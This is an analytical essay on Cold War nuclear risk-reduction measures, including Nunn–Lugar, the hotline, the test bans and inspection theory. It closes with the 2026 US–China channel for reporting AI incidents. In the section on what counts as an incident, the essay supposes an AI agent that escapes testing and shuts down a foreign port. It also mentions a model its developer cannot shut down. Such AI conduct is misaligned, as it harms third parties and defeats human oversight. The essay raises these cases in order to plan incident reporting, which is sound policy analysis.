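In July 1993 Russia's minister of atomic energy told Yeltsin that staff at the Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 laboratories had not been paid that month. Two years later the head of a parliamentary subcommittee warned that the "catastrophic decline" in their incomes was endangering the safety of the arsenal. The director of Chelyabinsk-70 killed himself in 1996, apparently in despair over the unpaid wages.

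From 1994 the laboratories also worked on protecting plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the materials a thief would need to make a bomb. The American laboratories signed contracts directly with the Russian institutes, which was much faster than waiting for governments to negotiate. Russian staff installed better fences, cameras, scales and radiation detectors at the gates, often of their own design, and the Americans paid when the work was done. When the Americans could not enter a building because of secrecy, they sometimes had to accept photographs or a Russian colleague's word.

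In December 1994 the governments also agreed to let the laboratories exchange unclassified information on warhead safety, which went further than the hints about permissive action links in the 1960s. The Department of Energy took over the work on nuclear materials and later extended it to other countries. Congress gave the department about $6.4 billion for this work between 1993 and 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*.

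Jeffrey Ding thought governments need this kind of familiarity before they will share complex safety technology. The familiarity took several years to develop and started with a measurement that both governments needed for a treaty.

### What the program destroyed

Lugar liked to carry a scorecard. The last one to cover the full program in Russia, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013), compares what CTR had eliminated by May 2013 with what existed in about 1994:

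| | Existed around 1994 | Eliminated by May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range warheads (deactivated) | 13,300 | 7,616 |
| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 |

The program also improved security at 24 warhead storage sites and paid to move more than 600 trainloads of warheads to safer storage or dismantling plants.

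The destroyed missiles and submarines are easy to count, and Americans saw most of the remains. The claim that warheads were "deactivated" is weaker. The agency writes "up to 7,616" because it counts the warheads that the destroyed missiles could carry, and this figure does not show what Russia did with the warheads themselves. A separate commercial deal provides better evidence that Russia dismantled a great many warheads. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia sold the United States reactor fuel made from 500 tons of weapons uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads.

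By 2001, Congress had authorized more than $3 billion for the Pentagon's part of the Nunn–Lugar effort. GAO told Congress in 2003 that the Departments of Defense, Energy and State had spent $6.4 billion on Nunn–Lugar and related work in the former Soviet Union over about a decade. William Perry, who ran the Pentagon from 1994 to 1997, called the program "defense by other means" and thought it had bought more security per dollar than any weapon. He had an interest in defending the program, but $6.4 billion is only a few times the price of a single missile submarine.

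None of Cheney's 250 warheads is known to have gone missing. Blanton and Savranskaya give Nunn–Lugar much of the credit, which seems too generous for the first and most dangerous months. The Soviet and then the Russian army had brought the short-range weapons back to Russia by May 1992, before most of the American equipment arrived. The program has a stronger claim to credit in Ukraine and Kazakhstan, and for securing bomb material. In 1994 an American team packed more than half a ton of highly enriched uranium at a poorly guarded plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee.

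### Complaints about the program

Critics in Congress worried most that if the United States helped pay to scrap old weapons, Russia would spend the savings on new ones. In 1997 Russia began to deploy a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M. The condition against replacing weapons did not prevent this, since the president only had to certify that Russia was "committed" to meeting it. GAO auditors gave the critics some support in 1994. They thought that CTR officials had overstated the program's effect in Russia, and that Russia could meet its treaty obligations and eliminate thousands of missiles and launchers over the next decade without help.

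Supporters answered that the aid came as equipment and services, which Russia could not spend on missiles. But if Russia would otherwise have paid for the same work, the aid still freed money that it could spend on them. The supporters' better argument was that in the 1990s Russia would probably have left many of the weapons to rust. It could not pay its own bomb designers, and it asked for more help after the ruble collapsed in 1998. Russia also deployed the new Topol-M missile slowly, and its long-range forces kept shrinking for years. The saving to the Russian military was probably real but small compared with what the United States gained.

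Access was a constant problem. Russia kept Americans out of many buildings in its nuclear complex and parts of its biological one, so they could not tell how well it guarded what was inside. In 2003 GAO reported slow progress in securing Russian weapons sites. Russian officials had reasons for caution. In March 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of foreign intelligence, warned Yeltsin that the Americans wanted a full inventory of Russian weapons in order to take control of them, though he added that some agreements could still benefit both sides. Khrushchev had feared inspectors for similar reasons, but he was able to refuse them.

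The spending also started very slowly. By 1994 the Pentagon had authority to spend more than $1 billion, but it first had to negotiate agreements with several new governments. At first the president could fund projects only by transferring money from other defense accounts, after giving Congress 15 days' notice. In 2002 the Bush administration would not make the required certification that Russia was keeping its chemical and biological weapons agreements, and new projects stopped for months until Congress let the president waive the requirement.

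Some of the money was wasted. The Pentagon spent nearly $100 million on a plant in Siberia to dispose of missile fuel, then learned that Russia had used the fuel to launch satellites. The failure was embarrassing partly because auditors published it. If the United States had given Russia cash instead, it would have had trouble detecting such waste.

### The end of the cooperation, 2012–2015

By 2012 Russia was far richer than in 1992. The umbrella agreement was due to expire in June 2013, and the United States proposed to extend it with few changes. In October 2012 Russian officials said they were ready to let it lapse. They objected that Americans could enter Russian military sites while Russians had no similar right in the United States, and that the terms treated Russia as a country on aid. The Congressional Research Service notes that some American analysts thought the Russian position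 was reasonable. But Pentagon contracting rules required access to check the equipment, so American negotiators could not concede much.

On June 14, 2013, three days before the Nunn–Lugar agreement expired, the United States and Russia signed a narrower one. The Russian defense ministry took no part in it, which ended joint work on missiles, bombers, submarines and warheads, much of it nearly finished. Rosatom, the Russian civilian nuclear agency, would keep working with the U.S. Department of Energy on nuclear material. Lugar attended the signing and welcomed the new agreement.

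That arrangement lasted about a year and a half. Russia seized Crimea in March 2014, and the House of Representatives voted to stop the spending until Russian forces left Ukraine, though the final law dropped the condition. In late 2014 Russia told the United States it would no longer accept American help guarding its weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. A year later Congress barred new spending on such work in Russia unless the Secretary of Energy granted a waiver.

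The cooperation ended in two steps, for somewhat different reasons. Russia pulled its military out before the war in Ukraine, because it had money again and disliked the terms. The rest ended as relations broke down. Meanwhile, Russia and the United States went on inspecting each other's long-range forces under the New START treaty of 2010, which gave them equal inspection rights.

### Rivalry or its aftermath

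The main objection to using Nunn–Lugar as a precedent is that one of the two rivals had collapsed. In November 1991, senators spoke of having won the Cold War and called the Soviet Union a "former adversary". They feared thieves, warlords and civil war much more than a Soviet attack. The program may therefore show only what a winner will do for a bankrupt rival. On this reading, the events of 2012 support the objection, because Russia ended the inspections once it could afford to.

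Nunn and Lugar, however, wrote in their foreword to Harahan's history that the program proved cooperation possible "even under conditions of rivalry and distrust". Russia Matters, a Harvard project, points out that successive presidents in both countries supported the work despite bitter quarrels over other issues. It continued through the NATO bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 and Russia's war with Georgia in 2008, when each country still had hundreds of missiles that could reach the other. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Russian generals asked for more help moving hundreds of warheads by rail and strengthening their storage sites. The evidence that the Russian security establishment wanted the cooperation is better here than it is for the hotline or the test ban.

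Although the two governments distrusted each other, neither seems to have firmly believed in the 1990s that the other threatened its survival, so the program fails one of the two tests for a clear counterexample to the impossibility claim. It is also weak evidence against the confinement claim, because most of the weapons Russia destroyed were old or were ones it had already agreed to give up.

The November 1991 vote in Congress is harder to dismiss, because security framing made Congress more open to cooperation, the opposite of what critics of such framing say it does. Boren and others argued for helping the Soviet Union because its warheads could still destroy the United States. They could argue this way because the danger they described came from weapons that nobody controlled, which the Soviet government also feared. If the senators had thought Moscow was about to use its weapons deliberately,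 the same appeal to American security would probably have led to a larger defense budget.

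## Which conditions made cooperation possible

The failures of 1946 to 1958 and the five later measures differ in many ways, and a historian who takes them one at a time can make almost any explanation fit. Scoring them all on the same conditions makes this harder. The table uses eight conditions and adds one more failure, the ban on all nuclear tests that Kennedy and Khrushchev gave up in July 1963 in favor of a partial ban.

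### The cases side by side

| Case | Narrow hazard both sides feared | Little effect on relative power | Checkable from outside, or no checks needed | Few secrets exposed | A security agency gained | Counterpart could control the hazard | Recent shock | Leader compensated opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failed** | | | | | | | | |
| International control, 1946 | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | partly |
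| Open Skies, 1955 | partly | no | partly | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| Surprise Attack Conference, 1958 | partly | no | no | no | no | yes | partly | no |
| Ban on all tests, 1963 | partly | partly | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| **Succeeded** | | | | | | | | |
| Sharing the idea of coded locks, 1962 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | partly | not needed |
| Hotline, 1963 | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | not needed |
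| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Incidents at Sea, 1972 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | not needed |
| Nunn–Lugar, 1991 | yes | partly | no | partly | yes | partly | yes | yes |

The exposure of secrets is the only condition that cleanly separates the failed proposals from the successful ones. Every failed proposal would have revealed important military secrets to the other side. The successful ones revealed very little, except for Nunn–Lugar, and even there Russia kept Americans out of the buildings it cared about most.

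The effect on relative power comes close to separating the successes from the failures. No success threatened to shift the balance of power much, while three of the four failures did. But this effect has to be judged as the decision-makers saw it. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) points out that governments have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm or to make war less likely, and that Nixon wanted all three from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. Both navies also sought an advantage in the Incidents at Sea talks. An agreement can survive such motives as long as neither side thinks it is losing something important.

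Four other conditions were present at least partly in every success: a narrow hazard, an agency that gained, a counterpart able to control the hazard, and a recent shock. All four also appear among the failures. The counterpart's control may be necessary, but it hardly varies across these cases, so they can't test it. The Soviet government of 1946, for example, could certainly have controlled its uranium, so a lack of control did not cause that failure. A recent shock is clearly not enough, since Hiroshima did not produce international control and the Cuban crisis did not produce a full test ban.

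Checking was easy in four of the five successes. The exception was Nunn–Lugar, which depended on American visits that Russia tolerated mainly while it needed the help.

Compensation mattered only where a measure had strong opponents at home, and it also mattered who bore the burden. Kennedy won over the Joint Chiefs with money, laboratories and underground tests, none of which Khrushchev had to supply. Truman tried to reassure Congress by choosing Baruch, who then added penalties and a timetable that fell mainly on the Soviet Union.

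### Closer comparisons

The 1946 plan and the hotline differ in almost every way, so comparing them is little help in judging the effect of any single condition. Some proposals that were more alike but had different outcomes are better evidence.

The two test bans of 1963 are the best pair. The same leaders discussed them in the same month, after the same crisis and with the same public worry about fallout. The full ban required inspectors on Soviet soil and the partial ban did not. (They also differed in what they left for the weapons laboratories to do, so inspection can't take all the credit.)

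The Incidents at Sea agreement left out encounters between submarines, where the United States had a large lead to protect. Like the rules for surface ships, rules for submarines would not have needed inspectors, which suggests that relative power can block a safety measure by itself. Protecting secrets seems to have limited cooperation on coded locks for nuclear weapons, since the United States shared the general idea but refused to give China the details.

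The hotline shows how a shock can bring about agreement, since the proposal hardly changed between 1958 and its adoption in 1963. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a tension, which Thomas Schelling had identified, between the benefits two rivals would share and each one's wish to get the best terms. After the Cuban crisis, holding out for a larger disarmament program seems to have become harder to justify. Shocks therefore probably affect when governments accept a measure they already find acceptable, and do much less to make an unacceptable measure acceptable.

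### Too few cases, and chosen by hand

The table has nine rows, but eight conditions that can each be present or absent allow 256 combinations, so many explanations would fit it equally well. The successes are also not fully independent. The hotline, the Limited Test Ban and McNaughton's speech on locks all fall within the eight months from December 1962 to August 1963, under the same two leaders and after the same crisis. Any factor peculiar to that period would therefore appear in all three cases.

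Whoever fills in such a table knows how each case ended, and may decide that a proposal threatened the balance of power because it failed. Nathan Sears's argument risks the same circularity. The scores for secrets are fairly reliable, because Khrushchev and the Joint Chiefs stated their objections at the time. The scores for agencies are the least reliable, because so little is known about what Soviet generals wanted.

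The selection also leaves out most arms control agreements, of which the political scientist Jane Vaynman has counted about 225 since 1713. The five successes here are well-known ones that concern accidents, testing and unsecured weapons. They don't include the treaties that limited missiles, which matter a great deal to the confinement claim.

### Why inspection is so hard to agree on

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers a theory of why secrets matter so much. Coe and Vaynman ask why two rivals would run an expensive arms race when they could in principle agree to stay at the same relative strength and save the money. They don't think the usual answer, that each fears the other will cheat, is enough, because a government can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side inspect.

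Inspectors who check a base for banned missiles also learn where the base is weak. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of monitoring meets two requirements. It must make cheating likely enough to be caught that it isn't worth trying (transparency), but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better to attack or build up its forces than to keep the agreement (security).

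Coe and Vaynman distinguish "closed" deals, which each side checks with its own spies and satellites, from "open" deals, which each side can check only with the other's cooperation. A closed deal works when each side's own means of detection are good enough to offset the other's temptation to cheat. If they aren't, agreement depends on how much an open deal would reveal.

The theory implies that if inspections revealed only whether a rival was complying, a deal would always be possible, however great the temptation to cheat and however little the rivals trusted each other. The inspecting side would see any violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. In this theory, hostility matters mainly because it makes any other information that inspections reveal dangerous.

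The trade-off is worse for weapons that are small, quick to make or similar to civilian products, because they need closer inspection. It is also worse when inspectors could see other secrets nearby. An enrichment plant is large and may hold few other secrets, while work on turning its product into a bomb could go on at any number of military bases. The number of weapons allowed also matters. A few hidden bombs make little difference when each side may keep a hundred, but they could be decisive when the limit is zero, as it eventually would have been under the plans of 1946.

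### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies Coe and Vaynman's model by ignoring the difference between present and future gains. Suppose two rivals agree to ban a weapon. In any year, a secret program would take 2 points from the cheater and have a 20 percent chance of producing the weapon, which would be worth 100 points. The expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 100 − 2, or 18 points.

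Keeping the agreement is worth 30 points to each side. A cheater loses those points if its program succeeds and becomes known, which has a 20 percent chance, or if the rival detects the program first. If *d* is the chance of detecting a program that has not yet succeeded, the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8*d*) × 30. Satellites and spies alone give a *d* of 20 percent and an expected loss of 10.8 points. That is less than the 18 points a cheater expects to gain, so a deal without inspectors fails. The expected loss reaches 18 points when *d* is 50 percent, and the rivals need inspectors to detect programs at that rate.

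Suppose the agreement holds as long as the inspected country loses secrets worth no more than 10 points to the other side. If each extra 10 percentage points of detection reveals secrets worth 5 points, the inspected country can safely allow detection to rise from 20 to 40 percent. The ban requires 50 percent, so the talks fail even though both countries would be better off with a ban and neither plans to cheat.

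Either of two changes could make an agreement possible. Narrower inspections might give away only 2 points for each 10 percentage points of detection. The country could then allow up to 70 percent, and any level from 50 to 70 percent would work. Or better satellites might raise detection to 50 percent without any inspectors.

Cooperation on a hotline is much easier to sustain. Suppose a government saves 1 point in salaries and equipment by letting the line go dead, but loses 5 points of protection against accidental war if it is caught. With a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss equals the saving, so the government gains nothing from neglect. Test messages went out every two hours, so the actual chance was close to 100 percent. The line also used a commercial cipher machine, which revealed no secrets to the other side.

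### How well the theory fits

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Anyone could see a battleship under construction, and it took years to finish. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors, because a factory could switch from building airliners to building bombers, and Britain did not want inspectors to find out how low its military stocks had fallen.

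In a grimmer example, Iraq under Saddam Hussein had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections of his palaces and of the office that handled his personal security. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

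In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers, to be checked by inspectors, but no agreement followed. American officials privately doubted that they could accept such inspections themselves. By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could count each other's missile silos from space, and the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced an agreement. It limited launchers, which satellites could see, but not the missiles themselves.

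Missiles on trucks were harder to monitor than missiles in silos. From 1980 to 1983 the superpowers failed to agree on limits for intermediate-range missiles, while the United States asked for inspections "anytime anywhere". In the second round of talks, American engineers devised a sensor for the gate of one Soviet factory. It could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing how the permitted ones worked. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 eliminated all of both sides' land-based intermediate-range missiles.

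The theory accounts well for the failures in the table and for the split between the two test bans. It explains less about harassment at sea or the hotline, where there was little to inspect. The trade-off also depends on how leaders see it, not only on the weapons. Soviet leaders changed their minds about inspection partly because they decided that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, which had little to do with national security, even though the factories and their secrets had not changed. Coe and Vaynman handle this by measuring how severe the trade-off seemed to officials at the time. But this means a change of leadership can make an impossible deal possible, so politics matters more than the theory first suggests.

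Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a state was complying. The Authority proposed in 1946 would have been something like this. But both sides would have to believe that the inspector was honest and that the other side had not planted spies among the inspector's staff, and the experience in Iraq suggests that this trust would be hard to establish.

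### Détente

Perhaps the rivals cooperated when they had already become less hostile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, restates a version of this argument, drawing on the strategist Colin Gray. It dismisses the idea that hostile opponents will limit capabilities they consider critical. If this is right, rivals reach agreements only when the rivalry has eased or when the agreements limit nothing important.

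Better relations helped. Nixon and Brezhnev's 1972 summit gave the navies a deadline for their agreement on incidents at sea, and Nunn–Lugar is hard to imagine without the Soviet collapse. But better relations don't easily explain the timing of other cases. McNaughton gave his speech two months after the Cuban crisis. The United States offered talks on incidents at sea in April 1968, during the Vietnam War, and both navies kept to the agreement in 1983 and 1984. The two governments signed the agreement to add fax to the hotline ten months after a Soviet fighter shot down the Korean airliner.

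Friendlier relations were not enough, either. The Geneva summit of 1955 was so cordial that journalists wrote about "the spirit of Geneva", but Khrushchev still rejected Open Skies there. In 1963, better relations were also a result of cooperation as well as a cause of it, since the hotline and the test ban made up much of the thaw that followed the Cuban crisis.

Gray's point is stronger if limited to weapons that governments consider critical. In four of the five successes, governments gave up no such weapons, and in the fifth they gave up atmospheric tests, which their armed forces could do without.

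### Public and scientific pressure

Public protest explains one of the five successes quite well. The 1963 test ban would probably not have happened without the campaign against fallout, though protest does not explain its timing. In the other cases, the public played little part or made cooperation harder. The naval talks benefited from the lack of publicity, and voters' dislike of foreign aid nearly stopped Nunn–Lugar. Jess Gorkin campaigned for a hotline in a magazine with millions of readers, but governments built it only three years later, after a crisis. Atomic scientists also campaigned hard for international control in 1945 and 1946, without success.

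Experts with access to officials had more influence than experts who addressed the public. Schelling proposed a hotline, Fred Iklé proposed locks on nuclear weapons, and Ashton Carter briefed the senators who wrote the Nunn–Lugar law. Each offered a specific device or program that would make Americans safer, and had it ready when officials began looking for one. This kind of influence is easy to miss because it doesn't involve public demonstrations.

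### Domestic politics

Political upheaval might also explain when rivals agree. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026), who also co-wrote the inspection theory, argues that a change of leader or serious unrest in one country makes its rival less sure what to expect. That uncertainty can lead to an agreement in two ways. In what Vaynman calls hedging, governments that had been cooperating informally may want a written agreement with light monitoring in case the other side changes course. In what she calls risking, governments that had expected only cheating may decide that a deal is now worth a try, but with intrusive monitoring because they still expect to be cheated.

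A government can become less certain that its rival will cheat and still expect it to. If it once put the chance of cheating at 90 percent and now puts it at 55 percent, a well-monitored deal may look worth the risk.

Vaynman's main Cold War case is the INF Treaty. In September 1987, three months before the signing, Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. She thinks such doubts probably made the treaty possible. Her other detailed cases are the Lahore Declaration between India and Pakistan (1999), the peace between Egypt and Israel (1979) and the Iran nuclear deal (2015).

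Vaynman does not closely study the five successes discussed here, but her theory can be tested on them. It fits Nunn–Lugar rather well, since the United States took a risk on a country in upheaval and used visits to check the results. It fits 1962 and 1963 badly. Kennedy and Khrushchev had both been in office for some time, each knew roughly what to expect of the other, and the shock came from abroad. Brezhnev and Nixon were also well established by 1972. These cases show that upheaval was not a requirement, but they do not refute Vaynman, who argues about what upheaval makes more likely and says that agreements can happen in stable times too.

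Ordinary domestic politics mattered less and mostly affected the details. It determined what concessions the Joint Chiefs received for their support in 1963, and in November 1991 it delayed aid to the Soviet Union by twelve days and halved the sum. These pressures can shift an agreement by weeks or change the concessions or money it requires, but they don't explain why governments could sign a partial test ban and not a full one.

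### Back to the three versions of the claim

Security framing does not make cooperation impossible. Showing this requires a measure that came while both governments still saw each other as mortal threats and that their security establishments at least accepted. The Limited Test Ban meets both conditions on the American side, since the Joint Chiefs accepted the treaty in the same statement that described Communism as committed to destroying American society. The evidence for the Soviet side comes mainly from the navy, which helped write the rules on incidents at sea and followed them in some of the worst years of the rivalry.

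The confinement claim, that such governments can manage only narrow risk reduction, describes most of these cases fairly well. The Limited Test Ban is moderate evidence against it, and the missile treaties are stronger evidence. SALT I capped the launchers of both sides' most valued weapons, though it left them free to put more warheads on each missile. The INF Treaty went further and required both sides to destroy modern missiles that their armies wanted to keep. A defender of the claim can point out that Gorbachev was already moving away from the old view of the West by 1987, but many American officials did not yet believe he was, and they agreed to the treaty because they could verify compliance. Limiting cooperation to narrow risk reduction looks like a strong tendency, with exceptions where monitoring was good enough.

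The evidence is consistent with the third version, that national security thinking prevents a response sufficient to remove the danger. When the hotline opened in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union had about 33,700 nuclear warheads, according to estimates in *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, which the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP compiled from older figures. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, nearly all of them American or Soviet. The arsenals had roughly doubled since the hotline opened, although the test ban was in force for nearly all of that time and the naval agreement for the last 14 years.

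These totals are rough. The Brookings Institution's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-1996* (1998) describes the number of Soviet short-range weapons as very uncertain. American figures are firmer. The US Department of Energy (2024) counts 22,217 warheads in late 1989, well below the 1967 peak, so almost all the later growth was Soviet. The hotline and the naval rules were not meant to limit warheads, so this growth does not mean they failed. They made some paths to war less likely, though the damage a war could do kept growing.

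The world had about 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026, according to SIPRI's *World nuclear forces*. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) credits arms control treaties with making the enormous American and Russian reductions possible. But Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the decline came in the 1990s. By then the two governments no longer regarded each other as mortal enemies. Some of the largest cuts, in short-range weapons, began in 1991 with parallel announcements by Bush and Gorbachev, not with a treaty.

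Small measures during the rivalry and deep cuts after it are roughly what the insufficiency claim predicts. We would also expect them if the Soviet Union had simply run out of money. The record can't separate the two explanations, because the rivalry and the Soviet economy collapsed together.

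## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Three years of earlier talks had produced very little. The agreement is a present-day example of rivals working together to reduce risk, as Washington and Moscow did during the Cold War, because the two countries made it while competing openly over AI.

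### Talks on AI, 2023–2026

President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as closer to "setting up the table" than to a negotiation. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry, and neither side announced a result. The two governments later agreed to a second round but did not hold it while Biden was in office.

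Biden and Xi did agree on one point in Lima in November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American readout quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). They gave up little by agreeing, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and neither could check what the other had built. But they identified one narrow danger that both feared, which their governments had failed to do in the Geneva talks.

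The talks resumed under President Donald Trump. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would discuss AI, and a Chinese spokesman confirmed the agreement on May 19 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists. The Chinese ambassador in Washington had spoken more broadly of a "race to the top" on safety.

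### The American offer

On September 20, 2026, four days before Xi and Trump were due to hold talks at the White House, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Xinhua reported only that the two men had discussed AI-related issues.

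Trade talks are a little odd as a setting for a security measure. China's commerce ministry said on September 24 that the two sides had just held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and White House security staff had gone to Geneva to discuss AI in 2024, but in 2026 the discussion was handled by the officials negotiating tariffs and farm purchases.

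The summit ended on Friday, September 25. That afternoon, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders had finished without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a list of results that included the channel, and the Chinese government published its own list the next day.

### The two texts

The governments did not issue a joint text on AI. Each published a few sentences of its own. The American ones appeared in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. They are nearly the same apart from a few words:

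| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| The technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
| The dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agreed "on the establishment of" it |
| Its purpose | to exchange views on risks and benefits | to exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

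"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for the superhuman systems that Leopold Aschenbrenner had in mind, so the channel could cover an accident with an ordinary system. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. China's text used only "AI", so either Xi had not agreed or his government did not feel bound by the agreement.

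The difference in names is probably harmless, since both sides know what technology they are discussing. The word "incident" is more likely to cause trouble, because both texts use it without defining it. The phrase "surprise attack" hid a similar disagreement in 1958.

The published commitments are also much less detailed than those of 1963, when American and Soviet delegates signed a memorandum specifying the hotline's circuits and equipment. The first test message went out ten weeks later.

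### Winning and warning

American officials defended the channel as a matter of national security. Bessent said in September that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats", and that the world's two leading AI powers should be more transparent to each other. On November 10 he said in New York that the new dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but that Americans should have "no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

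Trump still saw AI as a race with China. He had said that "whoever wins AI wins", and he resisted calls to slow development because he thought that would help China catch up. Even as he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

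China also combines the two aims. Its latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, but a 2021 official paper warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. Lonergan adds that Chinese leaders worry about how AI could affect both international security and the Communist Party's hold on power.

The United States and China both treat AI as a contest between nations, yet they have agreed on this safety measure for national reasons, which critics of security framing say cannot happen. The agreement is weak evidence against those critics so far, because neither government has given anything up. There is also little sign of what the two security establishments think. An economic official made the American offer and another received it on Beijing's behalf, whereas the Joint Chiefs ran the American end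 of the 1963 hotline and admirals negotiated the rules on incidents at sea. The Pentagon and the Chinese military may both be content with the channel, or may have had no reason yet to object.

US–China relations are far from their worst. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging. Trump told Xi that with the two of them in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Someone who thinks rivals cooperate only during a thaw could fairly cite this case.

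### Chips stay outside

The sentences on AI in the September texts do not mention American export controls on advanced chips, the most important restriction either country places on the other's AI industry. This omission does not prove that the negotiators had ruled the subject out, but the United States made no concession on chips in return for the channel and kept tightening the controls. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power.

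Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license. He also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were using against computer networks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports these remarks. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new chip restrictions would test the improvement in relations.

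Leaving out chips probably made the channel easier to agree on, much as leaving out submarines had helped the Incidents at Sea agreement. In 2024 Chinese officials had used part of the only meeting on AI risk to protest American restrictions. If the two countries had needed to settle their dispute over chips first, the channel might have been delayed as long as the hotline was when the Soviet Union tied it to general disarmament.

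### What counts as an incident

The day after the summit, Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. By November 17, Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. But public statements still did not show who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

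Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent escapes the test and breaks into a Chinese port's computers, stopping the cranes. The company notices first and has to decide whether to tell the US government, and how soon. An American official then has to decide whether a stopped port is serious enough to report to China, and whether to wait until engineers know what happened. A Chinese official has to receive the warning, believe it, and get it to whoever is considering a response before that person concludes that the United States attacked the port on purpose.

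Each step needs a rule or a person with authority. A low threshold for reporting would fill the line with trivial reports, each of which might reveal something about the sender's systems, while a high threshold might delay a warning until the other side has already noticed the damage and drawn its own conclusions. A government may also hesitate to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a model.

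In 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union listed the events they would report to each other by hotline. That was easier than listing AI incidents would be, because officers on both sides knew what a missile launch or a nuclear detonation was. There is no settled definition of an AI incident, but the United States and China could start with a few clear cases, such as a model that damages infrastructure in the other country or one that its developer can no longer shut down.

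### The exchange due in November

It is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place as a separate meeting. Bessent said on November 10 that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on November 19 and discussed AI among many other topics. That conversation may have been the promised exchange, but the published accounts do not describe it that way, and they give no details about the channel.

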